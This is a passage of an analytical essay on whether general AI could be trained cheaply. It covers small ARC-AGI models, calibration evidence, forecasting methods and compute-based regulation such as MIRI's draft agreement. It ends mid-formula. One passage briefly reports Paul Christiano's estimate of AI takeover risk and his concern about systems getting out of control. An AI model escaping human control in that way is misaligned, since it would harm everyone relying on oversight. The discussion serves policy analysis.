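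In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, presented the Tiny Recursive Model. It has only 7 million parameters and improves its answer by passing it through the same network repeatedly. She reported that the model scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 after training on ARC-style puzzles and altered copies of them.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a higher score from a transformer with 75 million parameters. Training it from scratch and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one H100 chip, which costs less than $10 at $2 an hour. The model could make two guesses per puzzle. Eight such models combined scored about 80 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, one model scored about 17 percent and the eight combined scored about 22 percent.

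The developers reported these results themselves, using the public puzzles. They trained the model only on ARC data, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the final answers, and recolored, rotated and resized the grids to produce more practice material. These methods are legitimate, but developers who check a system against public puzzles while building it can end up tuning it to them. A test on hidden puzzles, run by someone else, would provide better evidence.

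Cognizant says the result matches those of much larger language models, but the best of them score higher. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified a score of 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle. The small model is much cheaper, especially since Google's price excludes the cost of building Gemini, but it leaves about a quarter of the puzzles unsolved.

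AlexNot, a program by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, uses no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that turns a puzzle's "before" grids into its "after" grids, guided by built-in patterns. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report a score of 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. Combining AlexNot with the neural system that won the previous year's contest gave 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The paper is self-published, and it describes the program as a proof of concept, not a reason to abandon neural networks.

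These systems show that some reasoning tasks don't need a giant model. They are weak evidence about general AI because people did the general part of the work. Cognizant's researchers realized that the model should know each cell's row and column, and they designed the altered puzzles it practiced on. The model's vocabulary is only ten colors and four punctuation marks, so it can't read a sentence. Case and Danger gave AlexNot patterns based on concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting. They also stress that Chollet's original test was meant to detect a bare minimum of flexible reasoning, not to show that a system is generally intelligent.

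The drop from 76 to 17 percent on the harder puzzles suggests that the small model's skill doesn't extend far even within this narrow kind of task. AlexNot offers slightly better evidence of generality, since Case and Danger adapted its approach to discover equations from measurements in physics and biology, though they had to build a separate version to do it.

Small systems now do surprisingly well on a test designed to resist memorization. This weakens the argument that no cheap route to general AI exists because one would already have produced partial successes. But cheap specialized programs would exist with or without such a route. To count as an early version of general AI, one of these systems would have to learn new kinds of task without people redesigning it each time.

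### Copying is cheaper than discovering

Many cheap models get part of their ability from distillation, or training on a larger model's answers. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train the larger model. That 3 percent doesn't include the compute for the larger model, which has to be trained first.

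A distilled general AI would therefore not count here as a cheap route, because somebody would already need a general AI to make it. It would still be very important, because a general AI that anyone could copy for a few thousand dollars would spread quickly, whatever the first one cost.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the best-known case of low reported costs. It said that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, worth $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, though many news reports treated it as the cost of the whole project. DeepSeek then built R1, a reasoning model, on V3, and R1 seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI thinks that ordinary efficiency gains, perhaps with a lot of distillation, could explain this without any secret shortcut.

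Later models that anyone can download have also followed the leading models closely. In Scher's data, Grok 4 was the first model to score 65 on a widely used index of ability, in July 2025. DeepSeek's openly available V3.2-Exp passed that score 12 weeks later with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. This comparison may overstate DeepSeek's achievement, because Grok 4 may have used its compute inefficiently. Scher's data also leave out many closed models whose compute nobody can estimate, and some of these may have reached the same score earlier.

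Even so, a delay of months is much too short for a follower to have repeated the leaders' years of experiments. The gap between leading and open models therefore measures how fast knowledge spreads. It isn't evidence that the knowledge took little research to find, or of how long it would take to discover a cheap method if nobody had built an expensive one first. The gap matters for laws that single out models by their training compute, since a model below the threshold can match last year's model above it.

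### Which results would change the odds?

Small models that copy the abilities of large ones will keep appearing whether or not general AI has a cheap route, so they should hardly change one's credence that such a route exists. Results from small systems that learned nothing from larger ones would be much more informative. Suppose a team spends $50,000 on a single training run, using only text and recordings made by people, and the system then learns bookkeeping, software repair and classroom teaching about as fast as a new employee would. If this result is ten times as likely when a cheap route exists as when none does, it should raise credence in a cheap route from 10 percent to 53 percent.

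Steady progress on a fixed compute budget would be a less dramatic sign. One could hold a yearly contest in which every team gets 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and the same training text. The text would date from before language models became common, so no team would benefit from their output. If the winning system became much more capable every year, the gains would have to come from better methods. If the gains vanished once teams could no longer learn from larger models, that would suggest most of the measured fall in costs came from copying those models.

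A long slowdown in efficiency gains would be evidence against a cheap route. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that if efficiency only doubled every five years, it would be reasonable to conclude that progress had slowed. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result would take about 50 years to fall a thousandfold. If such a slowdown is half as likely when a cheap route exists as when none does, observing it would lower a 10 percent credence in a cheap route to about 5 percent. This assumes that many people were still looking for methods that work on small budgets. If companies had simply stopped testing ideas that didn't suit their largest machines, the slowdown would be weak evidence about whether a cheap route exists.

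## How should a claim of near-certainty be checked?

Someone who puts the chance that a cheap route to general AI exists at under 1 percent has usually combined several judgments, such as how well people have searched for one and how much computing a brain does. Nobody can check that estimate yet. But psychologists have checked many thousands of confident statements on other subjects, and people who were almost sure were wrong far more often than they expected.

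### How often are near-certain people wrong?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock gave the experts three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and they rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. He then measured their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities matched how often the events occurred. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives the results for 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of those they considered certain did not.

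On that scale, someone who thinks an event has a 3 percent chance has to round it to 0, so not all of these experts were claiming to be 99 percent sure. But even if they meant 5 percent, the events happened three times as often as that.

People are just as overconfident about quantities. In the late 1960s, Alpert and Raiffa asked people to estimate numbers they did not know (*A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, online edition 2013). For each number, people gave a range, chosen so that they saw a 1 percent chance that the true value was below it and a 1 percent chance that it was above. Only 2 percent of the true values should have fallen outside these ranges, but about 40 percent did. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 38 to 48 percent fell outside, and at least 30 percent still did after the subjects had seen how badly they were doing.

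*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed this and similar experiments and found that 20 to 50 percent of true values typically fell outside the ranges that subjects were 98 percent sure contained them. In one experiment, subjects received years of past data with every question. If they had given the lowest and highest past values as their range, it would have contained the true value on 11 of the 14 questions. They chose narrower ranges, and 42 percent of the true values fell outside them.

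Some people do much better. Weather forecasters, who make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right, were well calibrated in most of the studies that Lichtenstein and her colleagues reviewed. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts about world events by 2,860 people. Overconfidence averaged only 3 percent, though it was worse on the most confident forecasts. Among people who had an hour of training and worked in teams, it averaged 1 percent.

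Moore and colleagues point out that Tetlock's experts had no training, little practice, no reward for accuracy and no timely feedback. People who deny that a cheap route exists also get little feedback, so their record is probably closer to those experts' than to weather forecasters'.

### Forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI or other global risks, and others were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

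One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to this and three other results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
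|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. A single mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress could explain all four failures, so they shouldn't be counted as independent. The failures are still a warning for anyone whose confidence about AI depends on one such belief.

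The same forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. Skeptics about technology therefore should not always raise their estimates. A harder test will come in 2030, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom is to judge whether general AI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that he will say it does, and the experts 9 percent.

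### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, but nuclei repel protons, so very few hit.

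The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. He later said that it annoyed him and that he thought of a way around the problem while waiting to cross a street. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more, and the process would keep itself going.

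Szilard did not know of any element that would work, so people overstate what he did when they say that he refuted Rutherford within a day. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938, and a team in Chicago that included Szilard produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction four years later. If Rutherford had said that nobody would get power from atoms within five years, he would have been right.

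Rutherford was also right about proton beams. But he generalized from the methods he knew to all possible methods, even though James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. Kolmogorov made a similar mistake about multiplication. So did a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that called spaceflight impossible on the grounds that a rocket in a vacuum has nothing to push against. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) says that the writer understood Newton's laws but never thought of a rocket that expels its own propellant.

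Szilard needed no money to think of his idea, but turning it into a source of power took a huge wartime project. So the story is a much stronger reason to doubt claims that something is impossible than claims that it will be expensive.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Rutherford could have calculated the energy balance of proton beams to ten decimal places and still been wrong about atomic power. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. If someone argues that an event is very unlikely, the probability they give holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound:

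P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a careful argument puts the chance that a cheap-to-train route exists at 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 10 percent chance that a route exists if it does. The total is:

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0051

The total is about 0.5 percent, fifty times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the careful argument is flawed. If that argument had given a probability of 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 0.5 percent.

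Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York State, physicists estimated the yearly risk of one kind of disaster at less than 2 in a billion. Part of the case for safety was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because, as with the evolution of intelligence, nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, but nobody could have known the flaw was harmless before finding it.

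*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater than that, so the number can't be anyone's real credence in a disaster.

### How likely is a flaw?

Someone could make any claim look doubtful by picking large values for the chance of a flaw and the chance of the event if there is a flaw. Evidence can keep both values reasonable.

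One can estimate the chance that an argument is flawed from how often similar arguments go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. That is a minimum for the share of papers that are flawed, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes. An argument about all possible ways to build general AI is harder to check than a medical statistic, so a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw is not excessive.

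It also helps to consider separately whether the background theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or somebody has miscalculated. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model ignored reactions in one form of lithium. Similarly, someone who argues from failed searches for a cheap route could do the arithmetic correctly but use a model that treats research teams as independent when they share an assumption.

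The probability of the event if the argument is flawed should be whatever one would believe without the argument, not automatically 50 percent. For a cheap route, the base rates from other fields suggested 3 to 25 percent, so 10 percent is a fair choice. The probability that a particular lottery ticket wins is tiny even if somebody has miscalculated the odds, because millions of people buy tickets and hardly any win. The formula therefore doesn't make every claim uncertain.

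If the argument against a cheap route is flawed, the chance that one exists might be 10 percent. The overall chance then stays below 1 percent as long as the chance of a flaw is below about 10 percent. Getting the overall chance below 0.1 percent requires the chance of a flaw to be under 1 percent, which is difficult to achieve with a single argument.

A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose two arguments each put the chance that a route exists at 1 in 10,000, and each has a 5 percent chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the chance would be 10 percent without a sound argument. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail only 0.25 percent of the time, and adding the second lowers the chance that a route exists from 0.5 percent to 0.035 percent. If a shared assumption makes both fail 2 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 0.21 percent.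 Physicists used two arguments to address the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. They first argued that any black hole would decay almost at once. In case that was wrong, they also argued that if such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed certain dense stars long ago.

### A forecast of under 1 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy contest. They estimated the chance that by 2043 there would be "transformative" general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, with a maximum of $25 an hour. The contest's judges had given probabilities from about 10 to 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten requirements and estimated the probability of meeting each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones were met.

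| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not prevent it | 70% |
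| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not prevent it | 95% |

Multiplying these gives 0.4 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give their lowest probability, 16 percent, to general AI being cheap enough to run. They estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, and give an 80 percent chance that general AI will need between a ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times as much. They also estimate that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expect at most a hundredfold improvement, which would still leave it 1,000 times less cost-efficient. AI will therefore be cheap enough only if it needs less than a thousandth of the computing they attribute to the brain. On a bell curve fitted to their 80 percent range (on a logarithmic scale), the chance of this is 17 percent, close to their 16.

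So they do allow for AI that needs little computing, giving about a 10 percent chance that it will need less than a ten-thousandth of what the brain uses. But the result depends heavily on where their range is centered. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough. Centering the same curve there, with the same assumptions about chips, raises the 17 percent to 79 percent and the overall forecast to about 2 percent. Making enough chips is also easier if AI needs so little computing. Raising the probability of making enough from 46 to 90 percent as well brings the forecast to nearly 4 percent, about ten times the original.

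Small changes to all ten estimates compound too. Adding ten percentage points to each, up to a maximum of 99 percent, gives a forecast of 2.2 percent. Subtracting ten points from each gives 0.03 percent, about one-seventieth as much. If the chance of failure at every step is half what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, the forecast is 12 percent.

They expected this criticism and concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They discuss two ways the method could mislead. One is overlooking alternative paths to the goal. They reply that their requirements don't assume any particular algorithm, and that their one strong assumption is that the AI will run on semiconductor chips. The other is forgetting that each probability should assume success at the earlier steps. They say they allowed for this, for example by assuming that chip factories and power plants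 would be built much faster in a world close to general AI. They also invite readers to put in their own numbers.

The reply about alternative paths is reasonable. The second problem is harder to avoid, because one discovery can change many of the probabilities at once. If somebody found a method that ran on ordinary computers, the running cost would no longer matter, and the world would already have enough chips. Setting just those two probabilities to 100 percent raises the product to 5.4 percent. A war over Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, would also do less harm, and an early discovery would leave time to recover from delays. Multiplication gives the right answer only if the forecaster has allowed for all of this at each step, which is hard to do by intuition.

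Ord's formula can also be used to test the forecast. Suppose that if the ten-step method is seriously flawed, the chance of transformative AI by 2043 is 20 percent, a figure within the judges' range. The forecast can then stay below 1 percent only if the chance of such a flaw is about 3 percent or less.

Even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast is right, it gives little support to the claim that no cheap route exists. They think transformative AI is rather likely by 2100. Their definition also requires robots and worldwide use, so the forecast could still be correct if somebody trained a general AI at home in 2040.

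### Are believers in a shortcut any safer?

Confident claims that a shortcut exists, or that somebody will soon find one, need the same checks. Tetlock's experts were wrong about 27 percent of the events they considered sure to happen, a higher error rate than for events they had almost ruled out. People are particularly bad at predicting when they will finish something. According to *Planning Fallacy*, only 45 percent of students in a study finished a project by the date they had been 99 percent sure they would meet.

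Forecasts of new technology have often been too optimistic as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions, starting in 1940, of when self-driving cars would arrive. By 2023, 27 had proved too early and the other four were undecided. The list doesn't give a reliable failure rate, because they chose the predictions themselves and several came from the head of Tesla. But it shows that well-informed people can keep making confident, wrong predictions for decades.

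Allowing for possible flaws in an argument lowers very high probabilities as well as raising very low ones. Suppose someone argues that a cheap route is 99 percent certain to exist. If there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10 percent chance that a cheap route exists if it is flawed, the overall probability of a cheap route is about 81 percent.

Predictions about a particular method also involve many steps. For general AI to be trained on a gaming card by 2035, somebody has to find the method in time, it has to fit in the card's memory, training has to finish in a reasonable time, and the result has to work outside a laboratory. If each of these four steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 41 percent. This calculation doesn't count against the broader claim that some cheap route exists, because that claim could be true even if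 any one method failed.

### Checks that anyone can run

One way to check a claim of near-certainty is to name the least impressive thing that will not happen soon. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not do within two years. By his account, the panel went quiet. Two members eventually answered, much less confidently than they had spoken about general AI being far off. People who deny that there is a cheap route can try to name the least impressive thing that a system trained from scratch for $10,000 will certainly not do by the end of 2028. If they can only name feats close to general AI itself, they don't have a detailed idea of what cheap methods can't do. People who believe there is a cheap route can name the most impressive thing that such a system certainly will do by then.

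One check is to apply the same reasoning to past cases. The argument that a cheap route would have turned up by now, for example, would have been wrong about fast multiplication in 1960 and powered flight in 1902, but so far right about home fusion in 1970. As with base rates, the cases should come from a list that someone made for another purpose.

One way to check a claim of near-certainty is to write down in advance which observations would change the credence, and by how much. This makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterward. It can also reveal that a credence is too extreme, because a person's credence today should equal the credence they expect to have later, on average. Someone who gives a cheap route a 0.1 percent chance of existing should therefore see at most a 1 percent chance that new evidence will raise their credence to 10 percent. If they think the chance of such evidence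 is 5 percent, their credence today should be at least 0.5 percent.

One way to check a claim of near-certainty is to offer a bet. Someone who is 99 percent sure should be willing to risk almost $99 to win $1. Nobody can collect on the claim that no cheap route exists, so the bet has to be about a particular feat and date. Long bets also tie up money. At 4 percent interest, $99 would earn about $48 in ten years, so the stakes should be invested or the date should be close. Someone who won't risk even $20 to win $1 on a one-year bet they call certain should probably lower their confidence, although refusing to bet doesn't prove doubt.

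A record of many predictions is better evidence than any single one. If a person makes 300 independent predictions and gets every one right, that is good evidence that they are wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Showing that they are wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time would take about 3,000 predictions, all of them right. Nobody has a record like that on what cheap AI can do, so anyone who claims 99.9 percent confidence has to justify it entirely by argument.

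## How sure must one be before relying on it?

Two people can agree on a 3 percent chance of a cheap route to general AI and rightly act differently. A student choosing a doctoral topic can decide that being 97 percent sure no such route exists is enough to work on something else. A government that writes its laws as if only giant companies could build general AI may need to be much surer, because a mistake would do far more harm.

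### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. A manufacturer should demand very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

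Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to others. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor who is about to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who is about to inoculate a monkey. If they are told the probability that it is safe, each can decide whether that is high enough, which a single verdict of "safe" wouldn't let them do.

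Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 percent has still accepted that the evidence supports that number. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas added that value judgments also affect how scientists collect and sort the evidence. In one study she discussed, of rats exposed to dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumors. Counting a borderline slide as a tumor risks needless regulation, while not counting it risks harm to the public. Either choice affects the probability that the scientists report.

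Estimates about cheap routes also depend on borderline choices. The base rates from other fields ran from 3 to 25 percent, depending on which past cases count as similar. Jeffrey's advice still works if researchers report the whole range and the choices behind it, because readers can then compare the range with how sure they need to be. Even 3 percent is too high for someone who needs to be 99.6 percent sure that no cheap route exists, since that leaves room for only a 0.4 percent chance of one. If 90 percent is enough, whether the estimate is low enough depends on which cases are counted.

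### Easy nukes

In 2019 Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organizations have produced. Bostrom imagined that people could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, so that anyone could destroy a city from a kitchen. Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes some of the desperate measures Bostrom thought governments might try, such as banning all nuclear physics research or getting rid of all glass, metal or sources of electric current.

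When Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody could have ruled out such a weapon. Physicists knew that nuclei held enormous energy but not what it would take to release it. They can rule out the weapon now because they understand why it would fail. A 12-volt battery gives an electron at most 12 electronvolts of energy, while forcing together two of the nuclei found in glass takes millions. Neutrons can enter a nucleus without overcoming that barrier, but ordinary materials release hardly any. Nature also contains only a few hundred kinds of nuclei, so physicists could measure how they react with neutrons. Very few can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and those few are hard to obtain in a pure enough form.

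Physicists have a list of nuclei, but nobody has a list of all possible learning methods, and no accepted theory explains what would make every one of them expensive. Confidence that there is no cheap route to general AI is therefore closer to what a physicist could have had in 1933 than to what a physicist can have today.

Even a good theory can leave some doubt. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Their report found it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction would spread, according to the reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. But it also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Relying on that conclusion still carried a lot of inductive risk, because an error might have killed everyone.

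Bostrom's broader hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be destroyed unless governments become far better at policing and cooperation. *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, an Aeon essay version of the argument, leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That claim is weaker than saying that easy nukes, or a cheap route to general AI, probably exist.

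The forum post *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world* compares easy nukes to powerful language models that anyone can download. But a company has to pay to train such a model and then choose to release it, so a government can at least try to regulate that company. If there were a cheap route to general AI, there might be no such company to regulate.

### Laws that count computation

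Many policies for advanced AI apply only to developers who use a lot of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rental rates used earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $22 million, so a $10,000 training run would use about 1/2,200 of the computation needed to reach the European threshold.

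Thresholds like these are popular for good reasons. Developers can estimate the computation before training, when there is no model to test yet. The thresholds also spare students and small companies the paperwork. The European law does not rely entirely on its threshold, since the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but only if officials know about the model.

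Other proposals would limit computing power directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A cap prevents general AI only if general AI needs more computing power than the cap allows.

A law can avoid that assumption by describing what a system can do. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban artificial superintelligence in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as including any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover most general AI. The summary mentions no amount of computation, and a person who built such a system at home could face up to 20 years in prison. The ban would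 be hard to enforce, because a computer in a garage attracts much less attention than a data center. The bill is also unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its models predict text before any refinement, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. This would reveal improvements from better methods as well as from bigger computers. But it works only for models that predict text, and only if their developers share the results. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

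### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed attempt to deal with better algorithms comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would divide training runs into three groups:

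| Training compute | Rule | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Under $22,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | $22,000 to $2.2 million |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over $2.2 million |

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. At 25 percent of their peak speed, they would take about a month to do 10²² FLOP and about eight years to do 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of the permitted size could not quickly carry out a banned run.

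Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a developer could match the results of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a hobbyist could rent for less than $10,000. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Governments might not be able to monitor them all, and the proposal says it would be morally undesirable to try.

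The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Governments would ban work that advances general AI or helps people evade inspection, while allowing specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only known methods, perhaps from a fixed list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

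They also accept that the agreement would not be robust to a completely different approach to AI that needed far less computing. The research restrictions could expand to cover such an approach, but officials would have to recognize it in time. Steven Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a general AI. Even ten H100s running for two weeks would perform only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both the number of chips and the training compute would be below the agreement's limits, so only the research restrictions could stop such a run.

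### A pause on algorithms

In November 2026 Paul Christiano also called for restraint in developing algorithms, though mainly for a different reason. According to *Paul Christiano*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano thinks AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies could then not risk slowing down even if they saw their systems getting out of control. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes the proposal more narrowly, as a pause on "certain kinds of algorithmic progress".

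Christiano is concerned about the largest companies, not hobbyists. A pause at those companies wouldn't stop an independent researcher from finding a cheap method, but it could make cheap copying less likely. A thief who obtained a company's best algorithms would avoid most of the cost of discovering them.

In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the speaker says there is no reference class for an AI takeover, so any probability is a subjective opinion. His own estimate is about 50 percent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the danger is high enough to act on even though nobody can measure it.

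### Can anyone regulate this research?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says progress toward general AI comes from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results online, and he calls regulating that activity "a hell of an ask". If they succeed, he expects tens of thousands of people around the world to be able to train a superintelligence. Knowing where all the large data centers are would then help governments only marginally. He also complains that campaigns against AI concentrate on language models. Researchers trying to replace language models can present themselves as allies of those campaigns, even though he considers their work the most dangerous.

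Restricting research also creates legal and scientific problems. In the 1990s the US government told Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer whose count of broken encryption systems appeared earlier, that he needed a license to publish an encryption program. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech. A US ban on publishing learning algorithms would face similar challenges. It could also block useful work, since the same algorithms may help doctors read scans or safety researchers understand dangerous systems.

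A ban would also make it harder to learn whether a shortcut exists. Physicists ruled out an easy way to make nuclear weapons by doing research that would have revealed one if it existed. If governments stopped people from looking for cheap learning methods, the failure to find one would no longer be much evidence that none exists. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think the danger from superintelligence justifies it.

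Limits on computing can delay general AI even if a cheap route exists. Suppose someone thinks large projects have a 50 percent chance of producing general AI by 2040, and independent researchers have a 6 percent chance of finding a cheap route by then. A rule that delays the large projects would address most of the risk. It may also delay the cheap route, because researchers use large clusters to run experiments and to train AI systems that help with research. Even a general AI trained on one graphics card would need many more chips to run millions of copies.

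Limits on large computers could also backfire, because they would give people with large budgets a reason to look for methods that work on small ones. Few of them have had such a reason so far. Anyone who proposes limits should therefore not assume that the chance of someone finding a shortcut would stay the same.

### When does a safeguard pay?

A government can compare the cost of a safeguard with the loss it would prevent. Let p be the chance that somebody finds a shortcut while the safeguard is in place and that the shortcut causes the loss. Let L be the size of that loss, f the fraction of it that the safeguard would prevent, and c the safeguard's cost. If the government cares only about the average result, the safeguard is worth paying for when:

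p × f × L > c, or p > c ÷ (f × L)

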